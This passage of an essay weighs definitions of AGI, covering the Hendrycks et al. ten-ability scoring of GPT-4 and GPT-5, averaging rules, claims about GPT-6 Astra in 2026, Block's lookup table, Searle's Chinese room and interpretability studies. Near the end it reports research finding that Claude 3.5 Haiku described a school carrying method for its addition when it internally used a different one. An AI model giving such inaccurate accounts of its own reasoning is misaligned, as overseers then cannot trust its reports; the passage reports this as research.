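*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses a more specific comparison group. It defines an AGI as an AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its cognitive abilities. The definition excludes physical skills such as movement and touch. It also excludes the combined expertise of a whole economy, since a well-educated person has only a small part of that.

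They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to decide which abilities to test. The theory comes from about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which people's scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who are good at remembering lists of digits are usually also good at remembering lists of words, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, a few broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones below those. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow it.

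Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system has to score 100 to count as AGI. They described tasks that anyone can use to assess a model by hand, rather than publishing a fixed set of questions that developers could train on.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
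| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put some nonsense words into alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts on other questions | 4 | 4 |
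| Visual processing | Choose the flat shape that folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4's zero for reasoning seems surprising given the Microsoft experiments. Bubeck's group found that it could track what two men believed about a hidden cat, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for understanding other people's minds. In one of their sample questions, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the model must say whether she knows about the mould. It has to work out that she can't see into the closed can, because this isn't stated in the question. The cat puzzle was much more familiar, which may explain the difference.

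Other scores are easier to dispute. GPT-4 received full marks for arithmetic, although Bubeck had found mistakes in its simple addition. The sample arithmetic task is a word problem about buying pens that uses small numbers, and GPT-4 might have scored lower on five-digit multiplication. It also received zero for vision because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it could not perceive images. OpenAI had announced a model that accepted images, so Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have scored GPT-4 without that feature. Crediting it would add some points but leave the total far below 100.

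*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism more generally. It praises the definition for naming its comparison group precisely, but distinguishes the psychological theory from the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made when they applied it to machines. Psychologists did not develop the theory to judge AI, so it is independent of the dispute, unlike the adapted tests, the weights and the pass mark.

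Equal weighting is one such choice, which Hendrycks and colleagues made to reward breadth. Factor analysis does not require it. A person who cares only about text could drop vision and hearing and average the other eight abilities. GPT-4 would then score 34 and GPT-5 would score 59. GPT-5's total hardly changes, so its shortfall does not come mainly from vision and hearing, though the working memory score would still include a few visual and auditory tasks.

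### The zero for long-term memory storage

Both models scored zero on storing new memories, since their weights stay fixed during use. Neither could, to any appreciable degree, do ordinary tasks that need such memory: recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the end of a story the user showed it the day before, or continuing to apply a correction.

A developer can work around this with a harness that saves notes and puts them into the next prompt. Whether the score of zero would then rise depends on whether the testers are assessing the whole product or the model alone. A product that looks up yesterday's notes has remembered yesterday's conversation, and a behavioural definition gives no reason to object to how it did so. In a test of the model alone, the notes are an aid, like a diary in a memory test for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds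 a similar gap in the testing conditions, because the definition doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

Notes also cover only part of the ability. They can record a name or an address, but a person who practises a skill for six months usually improves in ways they couldn't write down.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it does not show how a model from late 2026 would do. There is some indirect evidence about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester credited Astra with learning during a session, based on a test with unfamiliar games, but said the learning "dies with the run". If that is right, and testers do not count saved notes, Astra could score no more than 90 even with full marks for everything else.

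### How the scoring rule changes the verdict

Ten scores must be combined to give a verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, which gives low scores more influence. For two scores of 90 and 10, the arithmetic mean is 50 and the geometric mean is 30. An even stricter rule takes the minimum, so that a system's overall score is the score of its weakest ability.

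The table below gives an invented example. Each score is the system's mark as a percentage of the typical mark in the comparison group, capped at 100 so that a mark above the typical one earns no extra credit.

| Ability | System's mark | Average adult's mark | Expert's mark | Score against average adults | Score against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
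| Reading and writing | 72 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 76 | 40 | 95 | 100 | 80 |
| Reasoning | 54 | 50 | 90 | 100 | 60 |
| Working memory | 56 | 50 | 80 | 100 | 70 |
| Speed | 80 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory retrieval | 45 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Hearing | 42 | 60 | 84 | 70 | 50 |
| Vision | 36 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Memory storage | 6 | 60 | 75 | 10 | 8 |

Measured against average adults, the system's scores on the ten abilities have an arithmetic mean of 83, a geometric mean of 72 and a minimum of 10. If the pass mark is 75, the system is an AGI by the arithmetic mean but not by the geometric mean or the minimum. It would also pass a rule like the one in *Levels of AGI*, which requires a given level on most tasks, because it matches the average adult on six of the ten abilities.

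When the same behaviour is compared with that of experts, the system's arithmetic mean falls to 64, its geometric mean to 54 and its minimum to 8. It matches the experts on only two abilities and now fails by every rule.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. He proposes a family of averages governed by a number *p*:

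AGI_p = (the mean of s^p)^(1/p), where s stands for each of the ten scores in turn.

The generalised mean is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the minimum as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati averages the result over every *p* from −1 to 1, so the final score doesn't depend on a single choice of *p*. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24.

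GPT-5's geometric mean depends heavily on how zero scores are handled. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16. Keeping the zeros would give 0, and raising them to 1 per cent would give about 39. He also notes that the figure of 24 is close to GPT-5's results on a difficult reasoning test, but the two are on different scales, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

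His reason for penalising imbalance comes from human psychology. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, and a poor working memory can hold back reasoning. This may not be true of machines. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, so lacking one ability did not stop it from excelling at another. His approach is most convincing for work that needs several abilities at once. A lawyer who forgot every client overnight would not be good at the job, however much law they knew, although an assistant who kept good notes might help a great deal.

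The choice of average does not, however, affect which systems meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. No ability can score above 100, so the arithmetic mean reaches 100 only if every score does, and then the geometric mean and the minimum are also 100. The choice does affect how far short the other systems fall. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54.

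The choice of mean affects the verdict if the pass mark is lowered. With a pass mark of 90, for example, a system with no lasting memory could qualify under an arithmetic mean.

### Whether people would pass

Many humans would score below 100, which is a good reason to want a lower pass mark. Chen and colleagues argue that a standard that excludes individual humans is too strict. Hendrycks and colleagues say they test what well-educated people frequently know and can do. Yet their sample questions require knowing the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of a particular pose in Greek sculpture and the value of a constant in an integral. Many well-educated adults could answer one or two of these but not the rest. Another sample task is to generate a short video of somebody typing, which no person can do unaided.

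The requirements may be unreasonable in combination even if each is reasonable separately. Suppose 90 per cent of educated adults could meet the standard in each of the ten abilities. If the abilities were independent, only about 35 per cent would meet it in all ten. The real figure would be higher, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but still below 90 per cent.

*Levels of AGI* has a similar difficulty at Level 2, "Competent AGI". If the list of tasks includes many specialised ones, nobody reaches the median of skilled adults on most of them, so no human qualifies. Comparing people with experts in each field makes the level even harder to reach.

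So the reply is a good objection to requiring a perfect score, or to any standard that combines the skills of many specialists, but it does not show that GPT-4 or GPT-5 meets a behavioural definition of AGI. Nearly every adult can remember a conversation from yesterday, so the models' zero for memory storage would count against them even on a much more lenient standard. If a definition required 80 per cent on each ability, which is still demanding but leaves room for ordinary gaps in knowledge, GPT-5 would fall short on seven of the ten abilities and GPT-4 on nine.

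Under a lenient standard, critics would find it harder to argue that newer models fall short, because they would have only two or three remaining gaps to point to. They could reasonably insist that memory is required, since so much human work depends on it, but they would have more trouble insisting on musical judgement.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 made these questions more pressing. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared in a post that AGI had arrived. In March, Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he took AGI to mean an ability to create a billion-dollar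 company, but his September post did not mention that test, as Roytburg (2026) notes in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*.

Forrester quotes Marcus's reply that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. Huang did, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, but that doesn't make his claim false. The lack of a definition is the more serious fault because nobody can check the claim without one.

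Marcus's own test was a list of ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, bet on at the end of 2024. They specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Roytburg mentions three of the tasks: writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, laughing at the right moments in a film, and mastering a new video game within hours. She presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard concrete, but it predates Hendrycks and colleagues' paper by almost a year. The tasks also don't fit that standard well, because most well-educated adults laugh at the right moments in a film but very few could write an Oscar-winning screenplay.

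In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the model's release, Marcus called Astra impressive and said it seemed to be a genuine advance. He doubted that its ability to build models of unfamiliar environments would prove robust, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He described these views as very tentative. On 6 September he was slightly more generous, and thought Astra might meet one or two of the criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

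That is a long way from eight, but it is weaker evidence against Astra than it first appears. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses Marcus of moving to this list after helping to write a more suitable definition. The scoring rule supports the objection, because passing requires eight of the ten tasks, and ordinary people would fail if three were beyond them. Marcus and Brundage called success strong evidence of generality, but that does not make failure strong evidence against it, just as failing to win a Nobel Prize does not show that someone is a poor scientist.

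The easier tasks are more informative. If a model can't follow a new film well enough to know what is funny, it lacks an ability that most people have, and objections about Oscars don't apply. A list of only such tasks would be a fairer test of human-level ability, and failing it would be stronger evidence that the models fall short.

Forrester itself concludes that AGI has arrived, which shows how much the definition matters. Its first stage, "competent" AGI, requires only that a system work effectively within one domain under close supervision. This standard is far below what Morris and colleagues mean by "Competent", and a good specialised program with a little initiative might come close to meeting it. People who expect AGI to work without supervision have reason to be unimpressed. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his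 playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, looked for a test that could settle the matter. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), published on 10 September, it observes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It therefore compares Astra with a wide range of tests that researchers have proposed over the years:

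- Turing's imitation game: the Society has evidence from earlier GPT models, and none from Astra itself.
- The Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can originate something that its designers cannot account for through its design: again, the evidence comes from earlier GPT models.
- ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions: Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. The test's own organisers say that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.
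- The Wozniak Coffee Test, which requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home: a language model needs a robot body even to attempt it, so the result matters only to someone who counts physical tasks.
- Nilsson's Employment Test, which asks how much of the work that people do for pay a machine can do: the Society lists no direct result in its summary of the evidence. The closest figures are OpenAI's own, such as 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.
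- *Levels of AGI*: a rating would require Astra's percentile among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and a raw percentage on a benchmark doesn't supply that.
- Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks: the standard is eight successes, and Marcus allowed Astra one or two at most.

The Society also considers tests of game playing, robotics, driving, scientific discovery and the length of tasks a model can complete alone. It says nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. This weakens both Huang's claim and any confident denial of it, since Astra may or may not have the untested abilities.

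The available results are very uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, which is far beyond most educated adults. If Astra's score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench reflects failures at ordinary office work, its profile resembles the invented one above, though at a higher level. But without ordinary workers' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether 41.4 per cent is poor or excellent.

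The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Mathematicians had not yet checked it independently. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. A behavioural definition requires one system to have the whole range of abilities. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it cannot make up for abilities that Astra itself has not shown.

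## The case that behaviour alone cannot show intelligence

Critics such as Marcus would change their minds if the models behaved well enough. Some philosophers would not, because they think a system could do everything an intelligent person does and still not be intelligent. On their view, intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes grants that a machine might utter words, but he thinks no machine could put them together as people do to express their thoughts. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, the talking lookup table, that would appear to do this without thinking.

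### Block's refined definition

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block first improves the behaviourist view he means to attack. The crudest version is that being intelligent is the same as passing the Turing test. That makes the test infallible, so a clever machine that failed because of a broken keyboard would be unintelligent by definition. A better version is that intelligence is a disposition to pass, which allows for such accidents.

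The better version still relies on human judges, who might mark down an intelligent machine for its odd style or be fooled by a mindless one. Block's example of a mindless machine is ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. It looked for key words and answered with stock phrases, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

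Block therefore removes the judge. He doubts that anyone could say exactly what makes a reply "sensible", but assumes for the sake of argument that someone could. He also replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid is not disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to. On the resulting definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

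The usual counterexamples to behavioural definitions do not work against a behavioural definition of intelligence. A good enough actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any, so pain is not just behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) compares intelligence to fluency in Italian. If Pietro has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he is only faking his fluency to win a scholarship.

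### The machine that looks up every reply

Block's counterexample starts from the fact that a person can type only so many sentences in an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is also finite. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what one particular person would say, such as his imaginary Aunt Bertha. The machine then works as follows:

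1. The interrogator types a sentence.
2. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The interrogator types another sentence.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

This machine meets the refined definition because it can reply sensibly to anything, but it only matches and copies. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits its programmers with anything clever it types. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

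Psychologism does not require machines to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for human journals, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour doesn't count as intelligent. He cannot say exactly what his machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing that may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. He replies that a counterexample doesn't need to, since one could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better definition. That is fair, but it leaves him without a test for a language model, which differs from both his lookup table and his Martians.

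Block compares his machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and holds his own by copying each one's moves against the other. Because the moves aren't his, we can't judge Jones's intelligence from his play. Block considers the machine unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, not because it borrows from its programmers. He adds in a footnote that it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to borrow from.

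Critics often complain that language models only recycle what people have written. Block's argument does not support that complaint by itself. He says that if engineers equip a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence does not belong to their parents. No programmer wrote a language model's replies in advance, but it is still an open question whether training has given the model internal processing that Block would call rich.

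Some critics doubt that the table would really behave like an intelligent person. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than the nature of its processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block had considered that the machine might give itself away by knowing nothing about events after the programmers finished their list, and answered that an intelligent castaway wouldn't know about them either. To the objection that the table works only for a test of limited length, he replied that people die, so nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. These answers adequately defend the example.

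Someone can also accept Block's lookup table example and keep a behavioural definition, as Legg and Hutter do. Block is describing the ordinary concept of intelligence, so his argument does not rule out using "AGI" as a technical term for a certain level of performance. But someone who uses the term this way can't assume that an AGI thinks or understands, because the lookup table would also be an AGI.

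### How large the table would have to be

No real language model is a complete table of this kind, because the table would be too large to store. If a user may type 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible inputs. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10^320 entries.

A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (weights), each stored in 16 bits, holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. Even if each stored reply took only one bit, the model could cover roughly one input in 10^387. It could hold a complete table of one-word replies to three-word inputs, with 16 bits for each of the 10^12 inputs. But there are 10^16 possible four-word inputs, which is more than the number of bits in the model.

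The comparison can also be made without the gibberish that makes up almost all of the 10^400 inputs. Block assumed, arbitrarily by his own account, that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words. Five such sentences make 100 words, which gives 10^75 inputs. That is fewer than the atoms in the universe, but still about 10^62 times the number of bits in the model.

The model therefore does not store a separate reply for every input. It has to use the same weights for enormous numbers of different inputs, so it must have a more general procedure.

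A model can have a reply to every possible input without being intelligent. ELIZA did, in 200 lines, because it fell back on stock questions when it recognised nothing. A model may also still retrieve some of its answers from memory. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses a low estimate of five bits of information per English word. At that rate, two terabytes of perfectly efficient storage would hold about three trillion words. A model could therefore have memorised the answers to a great many common questions and handle the rest in other ways.

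Block suggested a similar machine, which might imitate an ordinary, easily distracted person by combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. The worry that GPT-4 works like this hybrid is much more realistic than the worry that it works like the complete table.

### What the size of the table can settle

Shieber uses the table's size to defend the Turing test. He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing the test can't logically guarantee intelligence. But he compares the test to an interactive proof, a technique from computer science in which a questioner checks a claim by asking questions that a cheat would almost certainly get wrong. Shieber argues that passing a long enough test is overwhelming statistical evidence that a machine has not memorised its replies. He assumes only that the machine is subject to some very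 weak physical limits.

His calculation of 2014 shows how weak these limits can be. People speak at about 200 words a minute, which at five bits per word comes to about 16.7 bits a second. Each extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the number of likely conversations by about 100,000, and the table has to grow at the same rate. The longest test a table can pass is

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds, where N is the number of bits it can store.

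Shieber imagines the whole universe filled with memory, with one bit in every Planck volume, which is far smaller than any particle. The table could then cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times as wide adds only 0.6 seconds, because the time grows only with the logarithm of the memory. If signals also have to travel from the memory to the judge in time, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. A more realistic machine, with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre, could cover 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, the two terabytes of the hypothetical model would cover about 2.6 seconds.

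Block replies to arguments about size that his machine only has to be logically possible. He imagines a world where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons write out the tapes, so that the whole table fits inside a human head. He also considers redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, meaning a demand for resources that multiplies with every extra step. But he points out that anyone who adds this condition has accepted psychologism, because it concerns what happens inside the system.

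Block also thinks the clause is ambiguous. If a system has to avoid exponential growth altogether, people might fail, because human brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some more efficient variant of his machine might pass.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin took Block's side in the comments on the Daily Nous post about the *Nature* Comment in February 2026. Another commenter asked whether any performance could by itself persuade him that a machine was intelligent. Maudlin said no and cited the lookup table as proof. He agreed that the table would be larger than the visible universe but said this didn't matter, because the example was meant to make a conceptual point.

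Maudlin is right that if "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", a single imaginable exception would refute the definition. But sensible replies can still be evidence of intelligence, and Shieber is right that a judge who has chatted with a machine for an hour need not worry about the remote possibility that it is a lookup table. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and says that some other argument against the test may succeed.

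Maudlin also makes the stronger claim that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being as large as the table. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Almost everyone who hears how the table works agrees that it is unintelligent, but nobody has a comparably simple account of how a language model works.

### The table as a rewritten mind

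The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts even that the lookup table is unintelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he first makes his own estimate of its size. He restricts the judge to inputs of at most 85 words, nearly all of them common, and still gets about 3.3 × 10^367 possibilities for each turn. For an hour of about 50 exchanges, he puts the whole table at 10^17,500 entries. His figures multiply to nearer 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect his argument. He uses the estimate to stop critics from quietly replacing the table with "a bag of tricks", which nobody has shown could pass the test.

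His main argument would apply to a table of any size. Suppose an intelligent program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, for example by writing a step out three times instead of telling the computer to repeat it three times. If the program will run for only an hour, they could in principle keep rewriting it this way until it was just a vast series of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this, reply with that", which is Block's table. None of the rewritings changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no point at which its intelligence could have disappeared. He concludes that if the original program has mental states, so does the table.

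The argument has two weaknesses. First, a gradual change can make a real difference even if no single step does, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Second, someone has to work out what goes in the table, which seems to require going through the steps that the model of Bertha would have taken in every possible conversation. All the thinking is then done before the test begins, and the table stores only the results. McDermott rules out a table written by actors because the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay. The same objection seems to apply to a table written by a program.

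His argument is still a useful warning against judging a system by a dull description of one of its parts. Ordinary computers look up instructions in tables, but this doesn't show that the programs they run are trivial.

### Searle's Chinese room

Block objects to one very simple kind of program, but the philosopher John Searle's argument in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) applies to all programs. Searle imagines himself in a room with a set of rules in English for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules, which refer to the characters only by their shapes, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, even though he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only follows rules about symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

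Many critics answer with the systems reply. They agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but say he is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outside the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this begs the question, because his head might contain a second system that understands Chinese although he does not.

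McDermott thinks Searle's example relies on the common mistake of picking one part of a computer, imagining a person doing its job, and crediting the whole computer with that person's mental states. Block also partly disagrees with Searle. He thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent, provided that the causal relations among their internal states mirror those among a person's mental states.

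The Chinese room is an argument about understanding, which is different from intelligence in the behavioural sense. A room that answers every question well has the ability to answer questions, whether or not it understands them. Someone who defines AGI as human-level performance on cognitive tasks can therefore agree with Searle and still call a language model an AGI. Block, however, uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, and anyone who uses it that way has to take Searle seriously.

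Chen and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction. One objection to their Comment is that language models lack a model of the world. They reply that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances, and so answer questions about them. Ali Hasan, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that this conflicts with Searle's argument, which they do not address. Searle's room and Block's table can both answer such questions. A definition that gives the table a world model is consistent, but it gives no reassurance to anyone who suspected that a language model was like the table.

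Feser's charge of circularity, that a "cognitive" task may just be one that requires intelligence, is also more serious here than it was as a dispute about wording. Writing a sonnet requires intelligence in people, but Block's example suggests that a machine could write one without any. A list of tasks that require intelligence in people therefore does not show what those tasks require in machines. Chen and colleagues could reply that they treat success at such tasks as evidence of intelligence. The question would then be how strong that evidence is.

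### Inferring intelligence from good behaviour

Chen and colleagues point out, in a passage that Daily Nous quotes, that people infer that others understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence.

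Maudlin agrees that this is the right kind of inference but says it must take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. His example is fruit in a grocer's shop. He can normally tell from a quick look that it grew on a plant. If he knew that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations, and that the shop might stock them, a quick look would no longer be enough. In the same way, good answers from an unaided human are strong evidence of intelligence because we know that the human has a normal brain. Good answers from a computer are weaker evidence because a large team of engineers built it to produce them. He denies that this is a bias in favour of humans or of biology, and says he would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that had evolved than to such a computer.

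His general point is correct, but knowing a model's origin weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Developers train language models to predict text that people wrote, so we would expect fluent, humanlike prose whether or not the models are intelligent. That training less obviously explains a correct solution to a problem that nobody has solved before. The engineers' involvement is also not evidence of anything like Block's list, because they did not write the replies. An automatic procedure adjusted the weights, and the engineers do not fully understand the result.

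Maudlin's standard is also hard to apply. He thinks we call others intelligent when we have good reason to believe they do something appropriately similar to what we do, but he admits that nobody knows how humans do it, so there is no clear way to measure the similarity. The standard is also hard to reconcile with Block's Martians, who count as intelligent although their minds work quite differently from ours.

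The main rival explanation of the models' success is the "stochastic parrot" hypothesis. Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), describing a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data according to how likely they are to go together, without any reference to meaning. Chen and colleagues reply that defenders of this hypothesis and the lookup-table hypothesis keep retreating to weaker claims.

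Whether the models' successes count against the parrot hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis means. If it means that models repeat stored passages, the arithmetic above shows that this can't explain most of their replies, and each success on a new kind of problem counts further against it. If it means that models only combine words according to statistics, it is true of any system that predicts text, however well the system performs. No result could then count against it, but it also predicts nothing about what the models will fail to do. If it means mainly that the models' words lack meaning, it is close to the argument of Searle, who allowed for perfect answers from the start.

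In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner argue that it is a mistake to deny that a system has some ability just because what it does can be described in less impressive terms, such as "predicting the next word". They call this the redescription fallacy. One could equally say that a brain only passes chemical and electrical signals between cells. Millière and Buckner still take Block's worry seriously. They think that good performance alone can mislead, and that researchers should investigate what happens inside the models.

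### Evidence from inside the models

Block's machine was imaginary, but researchers can examine the inside of a language model. They can record the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer, and look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts. They can then change one of these patterns and see whether the answer changes. This last step is important because a pattern might correspond to a concept without affecting the answer.

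In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. A model could have memorised this answer whole, but they found an intermediate pattern for Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had apparently worked out the state first and then looked up its capital. Both facts came from memory, but the model combined them in a way that would also work for other cities.

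The model's arithmetic was a similar mixture. To add 36 and 59, the model used one set of pathways to estimate the answer and another to find the last digit, and combined the results to get 95. The pathway for the last digit worked like a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. This table is very different from Block's because a single entry covers every pair of numbers with those endings.

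Nikankin and colleagues, however, found in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that other models did arithmetic by combining many simple rules, rather than by recalling memorised sums or using a reliable general method. Many individual neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and added a little support to the answers that fitted it. They call this a "bag of heuristics". The phrase recalls Block's bag of tricks, although the models had learned these rules in training and combined them to get correct answers.

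These results make it hard to argue that language models only retrieve answers. They do not show that the models have the richness Block wanted, since he never said how much is enough, and a defender of Searle would regard the processing they reveal as more symbol manipulation. Lindsey and colleagues also got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a simplified replacement for the model that does not match it exactly.

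Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released its weights. They have to judge it mainly by its behaviour, and memory could plausibly explain many of its successes, which were on familiar kinds of question. The models of late 2026 solve harder problems and write out long chains of steps, but those steps may not show how the models reach their answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught at school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, although they had found that it used a different method.

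## The case that "AGI" marks no definite threshold

Agüera y Arcas thinks GPT-4 is an AGI, Marcus thinks it is not, and Maudlin thinks performance alone cannot settle the matter. All three assume that the question has an answer. Others think it is badly posed, for three reasons that are easily confused: there is no single general intelligence for a machine to have, the label may fit but pick out nothing important, and companies define the term to suit themselves. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

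### Whether there is a single general intelligence

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems need different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children learn quickly because their minds are still changing, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning. She expects machines to face similar trade-offs.

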